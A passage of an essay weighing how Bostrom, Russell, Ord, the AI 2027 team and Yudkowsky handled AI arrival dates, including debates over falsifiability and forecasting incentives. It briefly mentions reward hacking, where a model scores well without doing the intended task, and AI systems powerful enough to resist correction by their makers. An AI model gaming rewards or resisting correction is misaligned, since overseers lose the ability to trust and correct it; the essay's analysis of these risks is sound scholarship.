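A forecaster who flatly named 2030 would give AGI's arrival that year 44 times the probability it has on the forecast with a 21-year median. If AGI arrived in 2031 instead, the forecaster would be wrong. Ord observes that academics may intend a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He warns that a whole community can lose its reputation when the year passes without AGI.

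A wide forecast is appropriate when the evidence doesn't narrow the date, and a narrow one would then be a mistake even if it came true. But a wide forecast earns little credit for being right. To learn who forecasts AI well, we need many questions with early answers, such as the length of tasks that models will complete by the end of the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own dated scenario on such questions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. The three books offer very few statements that anyone could grade in this way.

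Russell's claim about breakthroughs is a better test of his view than his eighty years, because it commits him to much more. If superintelligence needs six discoveries in a row, taking eighty years in all on average, the median wait is about 76 years, close to the first forecaster's 80. But an early finish is very unlikely, with only about a 0.01% chance of finishing in the eleventh year. Arrival in 2030 would be about 220 times as likely on the forecast with a 21-year median.

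### The charge that the warnings are unfalsifiable

Some readers of *Superintelligence* have objected that Bostrom describes so many ways AI could lead to disaster that nobody could refute them all. If a critic rules one out, Bostrom can point to another. Defenders reply that an aeroplane can also crash for many reasons, and nobody calls safety engineering unfalsifiable because fixing one fault leaves others.

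The defenders are right about the logic. Suppose there are five independent routes and each has a 20% chance of leading to disaster. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

Closing one route reduces this to 59%, and closing three reduces it to 36%. Critics can therefore make progress against a list, though slowly. A single discovery could close several routes at once, as a reliable method of giving machines the goals people intend would. The objection is fairer as a complaint that Bostrom's book lacks short-term predictions. One defender conceded that the book would have been more impressive if he had made bold ones that came true.

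A more demanding version came from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they attack a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The three founders accept that it would be unreasonable to ask for an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. But they say a theory of how AI learns is unfalsifiable in practice if it predicts nothing about earlier systems.

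They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence because a model could be friendly for many reasons. By the same reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. Without some specific sign of a plot, the friendly explanation is far more plausible. They also expect a long period in which AI can resist people in some situations but can't take over the world, and they think developers will use that period to find and fix problems.

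The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks, because people know much more about why colleagues bring food to work than about why a trained network behaves as it does. But it is reasonable to ask for predictions about earlier systems, and the same can be asked of all three older books. Russell does best. He traced the danger to machines that pursue badly specified objectives, and developers have since seen many small cases of this. Barnett and colleagues themselves list reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the intended task, among the most plausible future risks because it has already happened. It would have counted against Russell if such failures had disappeared as models became more capable.

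Bostrom's claim that people would get only one attempt is harder to test, because it concerns what changes when a system becomes powerful enough to resist correction. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's language models became much easier to direct between GPT-1 and GPT-5, which is some evidence that repeated adjustment works. Bostrom could answer that none of those models was able to stop its makers from adjusting it. He could give the same answer after every success with a system too weak to resist, which is why Barnett and colleagues find such arguments frustrating. Their own view, that people will fix problems as they appear, is also hard to test, because the clearest refutation would be a problem that nobody could fix.

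The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability famous as the mark of a scientific theory. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can refute the claim that a non-white swan exists somewhere. In a 2017 blog post, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström used the word "vulgopopperian" for people who find a similar asymmetry in every dispute and always use it to put the burden of proof on the other side.

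Häggström was answering two colleagues in Gothenburg who had attacked Bostrom's book and his own at a seminar in 2016. They argued in effect that people could assume superintelligence was out of reach until someone built it, and they dismissed opposing arguments as showing "mere logical possibility". Häggström set out two hypotheses: that superintelligence is too hard for people to build by 2100, and that they could build it by then if research continued unhampered. A stubborn believer in the second could equally insist on assuming it was true until someone proved that an obstacle existed. Häggström thought both demands were arbitrary and that people should weigh the evidence for the two hypotheses on equal terms.

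One of the colleagues compared the danger from AI to the non-zero chance that the particle collider at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström replied that physicists had published strong arguments that this chance was tiny. Nobody had done the same for AI, and a claim that the risk is low needs support as much as a claim that it is high.

This answers people who treat the absence of superintelligence as proof that it is far away. It only partly answers Barnett and colleagues, who ask for predictions about systems that already exist. The two hypotheses also differ in how easily they can be tested, even if they carry an equal burden of proof. People who think superintelligence is out of reach this century could be proved wrong on any day before 2100, while events can't refute those who think it is within reach until the century is over. Each year without superintelligence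 makes the first group look sensible, but a few such years are very weak evidence that they are right, as the two forecasters' odds showed.

### Pressure on the reassurances

An author who gives no date avoids being accused of raising a false alarm. If AI had stalled in 2020, the undated argument would have been only slightly weaker by the end of 2026, and nobody could have pointed to a year for which Bostrom, Russell or Ord had predicted disaster. Simon and Minsky lacked this protection because they had attached timeframes to their predictions about AI.

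AI didn't stall, and the passages that now look doubtful are those in which the three writers suggested there was time. Ord's "decades, not years" is the clearest case. Russell's breathing space depends on several breakthroughs still being missing, and some may no longer be. Bostrom put extra weight on late dates, which made the near future look a little safer than his survey did. Such passages helped cautious readers accept the books, because they could support research into a distant danger without believing anything strange about the next ten years. The passages also carried more risk of being wrong than the warnings did, because rapid progress could count against them within a few years.

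A reader who took the reassurances literally could have planned badly. Based on the 2016 survey's first answer, a 25-year preparation programme begun in 2020 had about a 32% chance of finishing too late. Under Ord's 2026 forecast, that chance would be above 50% if the programme had to be ready before transformative AI.

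## Whether leaving out the date was candid or convenient

Because Bostrom, Russell and Ord didn't predict a particular year, they didn't risk the embarrassment that Simon faced in 1985, when machines still couldn't do most human work. That was convenient, but their caution could still have been sincere. Similarly, a 50% chance of rain may be the right forecast even though it's hard to prove wrong.

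Four tests help to tell an honest hedge from an evasive one. An honest author gives a range of dates or some probabilities, so that readers can see how unsure he is. He doubts early and late dates alike, because questioning only the late ones amounts to arguing for the early ones. He says in public what he believes in private. And he asks for action in proportion to the uncertainty, without demanding sacrifices that make sense only if the danger is close. An author could pass all four tests and still have hedged because it was convenient. Failing one is better evidence of evasion, because it means he told readers less than he could have.

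### How the three authors do

| Author | Range or probabilities | Doubts early and late dates alike | Same view in public and private | Request fits the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Partly. He adjusted the survey's odds but gave none of his own | Yes | No sign of a difference | Yes |
| Russell, 2019 | Barely. He gave one figure, eighty years, without odds | Partly. He stressed early surprises but chose a late figure | Yes, judging by one leaked remark | Yes for research, no for changing the whole field |
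| Ord, 2020 | Yes for the century, no for the decades within it | Partly. He discussed both errors but wrote "decades, not years" | In doubt | Yes |

Bostrom's treatment of late dates is good evidence of candour. He moved probability to dates after 2075, whereas an author who wanted to frighten readers would have favoured earlier ones. This counts against the accusation of scaremongering, but it doesn't rule out every convenient motive, because the change also made his book easier for cautious readers to accept. He was less forthcoming about how much probability he gave to any date, even though he had written that refusing to state probabilities only hides people's ignorance. His remark about the reputational risk of bold predictions shows that he had thought about the incentive to avoid them, but not that he acted on it.

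Russell's readers can't tell whether he thought superintelligence was 50% or 90% likely within eighty years. But the estimate in his book matches a remark he made at the World Economic Forum, which he thought nobody would publish but which leaked. If he had privately held a more alarming view, he could have shared it there. This is only one remark, though, and the fullest account of it comes from Russell himself.

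Ord gave readers more numbers than the other two, and he asked mainly for research, which is a modest request if AGI has even odds of arriving within a century. But "decades, not years" is more dismissive of early arrival than the survey he cited. It is harder to say whether he was that confident himself, because of what he wrote six years later.

### Ord's defence of broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord gave the fullest defence of not naming a year. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 2029, nine years earlier, to 2126, 88 years later. He thinks everyone's forecast should have roughly this shape, with a peak fairly soon and a long tail of later dates.

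Ord's main reason for not settling on a narrow range of years is that well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of highly intelligent people would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that those who disagree understand the matter better. Ord points out that, among equals, the other person does understand it better about half the time.

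Individual forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI early. The forecast of his that Ord discusses is for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

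No single year can represent such a forecast. Ord divides it by American presidential terms, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Anyone who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. If Kokotajlo said only "four years", Ord expects that almost everyone would take him to mean between three and five.

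Ord thinks some disagreements about timelines come from people describing different parts of the same forecast. He believes both that AI could transform the world within a few years and that ten or twenty years is more likely, but one person may state only the first and another only the second.

He doesn't think uncertainty lets people believe whatever is convenient. If a mayor hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, he writes, the mayor can't assume it won't erupt just because experts find that credible too. In his example, the town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them. In July he told Wiblin (2026) that the best short answer to when AI will come is "We don't know", but he worried that a minister might hear this as permission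 to pick a date. He thought governments gave too little weight to early arrival, and that this was a bigger mistake than his friends' overconfidence that AI would come early.

Ord also does not think governments can wait until the experts agree. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events are already happening, when only crude, hurried responses will be left. So a government that delays because the date is unknown has in effect chosen one of the least effective options.

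A reader asked Ord how to explain AI timelines to friends who don't think in probability distributions. He suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI of this kind before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. He added that scientists usually stay silent until their evidence is strong, and that this is the wrong rule when the stakes are high and policymakers need even partial evidence. By that reasoning, Bostrom should have published his own odds in 2014.

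Another reader objected that people could argue for years about whether AI had become able to take over the world, so Ord's threshold was too vague to forecast. Ord agreed that it was vague, but he wanted to know the deadline for solving alignment. A precise milestone, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, would leave him guessing how it related to that deadline. That is a good reason for a vague definition, but the vagueness still makes his forecast harder to grade.

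People can also disagree about what a broad forecast implies. Ord thinks people already working on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. He wants some people to specialise in early arrival and others in late arrival, so that the community as a whole is ready for both. One critic accepted the broad forecast but thought most people should still concentrate on early arrival, because it is more dangerous and fewer people are working on it now. Ord agrees that early arrival needs extra attention, and disagrees mainly about how much.

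### Ord's concern for reputation

Some of Ord's reasons for not naming a year have nothing to do with accuracy. One is that a whole community's reputation could suffer if the named year passed without advanced AI arriving. In the essay, he also says that taking late arrival seriously includes avoiding statements that would make his side look discredited if AI took a long time.

Following this advice strictly would make people less candid. A researcher who gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years will seem to have raised a false alarm four times in five. If the researcher keeps quiet for that reason, governments lose a warning they need. Ord doesn't go that far, since he publishes his own estimate of about one in five. His advice is easier to defend as a warning against overstatement, such as saying flatly that AI will arrive in 2029.

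Reputation can also matter for unselfish reasons. If people stop listening to warnings in 2030, they may not be listening when the danger comes in 2038, as Cotton-Barratt had feared in 2015. But Ord doesn't give matching advice against statements that would look foolish if AI came early, such as "decades, not years". He may have thought this unnecessary because he was writing partly for people who already paid close attention to the possibility of early arrival.

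Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice* because AGI "might just be too close", which is harder to reconcile with what he told readers in the book. He wrote it in 2018 and 2019, according to 80,000 Hours. After it came out, he thought for some time that he couldn't write another, for the same reason. He estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plans to a real effect.

Yet the book gave AGI even odds of arriving within a century. If Ord had spread those odds evenly over the hundred years, the first five would have had a chance of

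0.5 × 5/100 = 2.5%

A 2.5% chance of finishing too late is a weak reason not to write a book. Either Ord privately gave the early years much more than an equal share of the probability, or he gave too much weight to a small chance.

The essay gives some support to the second explanation. Ord now thinks he overrated the argument against writing another book, because even a one in five chance that the book would come too late leaves 80% of the expected benefit. We also can't tell from his hesitation what odds he had in mind. If his next best project was worth nine-tenths as much as the book and would bring its benefits immediately, a 10% chance of the book being too late would have been enough to make him hesitate. If it was worth half as much, it would have taken a 50% chance.

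Ord told readers that AGI might arrive early by reporting the survey's 10% chance of it by 2025. But he didn't tell them that he had taken this possibility seriously enough to wonder whether the book was worth writing. Knowing this would have helped anyone planning for the 2020s, whereas "decades, not years" suggested that they had more time. The omission doesn't show that he meant to mislead anyone, and he may now remember his 2018 doubts as stronger than they were.

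Ord also held back a policy idea. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a transcript of the July interview, he recalls that about fifteen years earlier he wondered whether there should be a moratorium on AI that improves itself. He says people wouldn't have taken seriously a ban on something nobody could do yet. In *The Precipice* (2020), he wrote that those who urge caution typically ask for alignment research, not regulation. By 2026 he was publicly arguing for a moratorium on superintelligence. His explanation concerns what people were ready to hear, not whether the idea was right, though one thought from around 2011 doesn't show what he wanted in 2020.

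### *AI 2027* and its moving forecasts

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues took the opposite risk by dating their forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. They complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and said that concrete predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. Lifland, one of the team, said they hadn't known of any good scenario that followed events all the way through (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, AXRP podcast interview, 2026).

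The year in the title of AI 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began the first draft in January 2024, but it was never the team's median. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only his most likely single year. Lifland's median was 2031. Lifland later explained that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and that moving a nearly finished draft to 2028 would have taken a lot of work.

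The medians in the table are for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and, for the last row, from the shift of about a year and a half reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
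| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Both then moved earlier, and in August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates again. By November the team had moved its forecasts so much earlier that they were once more close to the year in the title.

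The older figures moved much further. In 2018 Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070, judging from an answer he gave on Metaculus. By November 2020 he thought there was about an even chance of passing a "point of no return" by 2030. If he had published a book in 2018 based on his median, he would no longer have agreed with its date two years later. Lifland's median moved from 2060 to 2038 between 2021 and the start of 2024. Bostrom, Russell and Ord would have had a similar problem with any year they chose, unless they were much better forecasters than Kokotajlo and Lifland.

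Journalists noticed when the medians moved later. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* began, "A leading artificial intelligence expert has rolled back his timeline for AI doom." The Guardian, The Independent and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories in January 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Some also compared the year the team had previously considered most likely with its new median, which exaggerated the change, and presented a forecast based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's. The team conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently.

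Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had called the scenario a work of fiction when it came out, went further and announced that its authors had "officially" postponed it. He wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Vice President Vance had mentioned the scenario by name, and that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was now angry at having been misled. The damage that Ord feared had therefore begun a year before 2027 arrived. The timing was also unlucky. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes recording a video on why experts had come to expect AGI later, but their views swung back before he could publish it.

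The team had met most of the standards for an honest hedge. Kokotajlo and Lifland published their probabilities, disagreed openly with each other and changed their forecasts in both directions. Few people read far enough past the title to see this. One reader of Ord's essay thought that a scenario set between 2028 and 2030 would have been more prudent, because the public would dismiss the subject if 2027 passed quietly. Another replied that it could be just as prudent to warn people about a serious danger that might come much sooner than they expect, even if the odds are below 50%. Judging by the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, a later year would have made the warning less useful.

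The Telegraph had shortened even Russell's vague estimate, so leaving out the year wouldn't have guaranteed better reporting. But Russell could say he had never given the newspaper's date, while Kokotajlo and his colleagues had to explain why they had put theirs in the title.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Five months after *AI 2027*, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gave no date. They explain that it is much easier to predict whether a technology will be built than in what year. If the laws of physics allow it and people keep trying to build it, we can fairly safely predict that someone eventually will, as a few people correctly did for aircraft and nuclear weapons. Bostrom and Russell had given much the same reason for leaving out the date.

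Outside the book, Yudkowsky has said more about timing. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would destroy the world before 2030. He also suggested on Twitter that children might not live to see kindergarten. One critic cited both and told him that he hadn't simply been saying "I don't know", and complained that he had argued strongly against forecasts around 2050 but had hardly ever challenged the shortest ones. If so, he doubted late dates more than early ones. The bet doesn't reveal his median forecast, because people can sensibly bet on something they think unlikely if the terms are good enough. But readers who know only the book would probably guess a later date than readers who also know about the bet.

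Yudkowsky and Soares also ask for much more than Bostrom, Russell and Ord did. They want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and they argue for it mainly from their confidence that superintelligence would be fatal, not from uncertainty about when it would arrive.

### Incentives to claim that AI is near

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2019 essay, "The AI Timelines Scam", that money and status encourage people to say AI will come soon. Funders favour projects that promise quick results. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a simulation of the human brain within ten years. His Human Brain Project later won a very large grant from the European Union, but nobody had simulated a human brain by 2019.

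Fear of rivals can also increase spending. Taylor pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, cost the government about $400 million and failed to produce the promised AI. She worried that people were using a similar fear to argue that "we" must build AGI before someone else does. She also thought AI researchers punished doubters, and gave the example of Hubert Dreyfus, whom they shunned after he criticised their methods in 1965.

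Taylor's argument counts in favour of Bostrom, Russell and Ord. If claims of early arrival attracted money and attention, the three did without that advantage, because they didn't claim that AI was near. Bostrom thought that the usual forecasts gave too little weight to late dates, and Russell thought that they came too early.

But some incentives in AI favour late dates. Several people replied to Taylor that most AI researchers thought AGI was far away, and that those who remembered the AI winters feared losing their funding after another round of hype. Nilsson had made a related complaint about his colleagues' concern for respectability. Scott Alexander, who later helped to write *AI 2027*, told Taylor that she could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards late dates. In 2014, the respectable choice for an academic may well have been to say that AI was decades away or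 that nobody knew when it would arrive.

Another reader pointed out that universities and research institutes benefit when people believe a new technology is dangerous, because governments then want their advice. That incentive exists whether or not anyone predicts when the technology will arrive. Bostrom, Russell and Ord all worked at universities, so Taylor's argument counters the charge that they exaggerated how close AI was, but not every suspicion about what they had to gain.

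Knowing a forecaster's incentives also doesn't tell us whether the forecast is wrong. Taylor was alarmed that 73% of technology executives in a 2019 survey expected AGI within ten years. Many may have believed it for bad reasons, but according to the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, they could easily be right.

A record of what Bostrom, Russell and Ord privately expected while writing would be better evidence of their motives. Kokotajlo and Lifland have published such a record for themselves, with some gaps. For the other three there are only fragments: Bostrom's postscripts to his 1998 paper, Russell's leaked remark and Ord's recollection of starting his book. Ord's recollection shows that he left out something readers would have wanted to know, but none of this evidence shows that any of the three avoided a date to protect himself.
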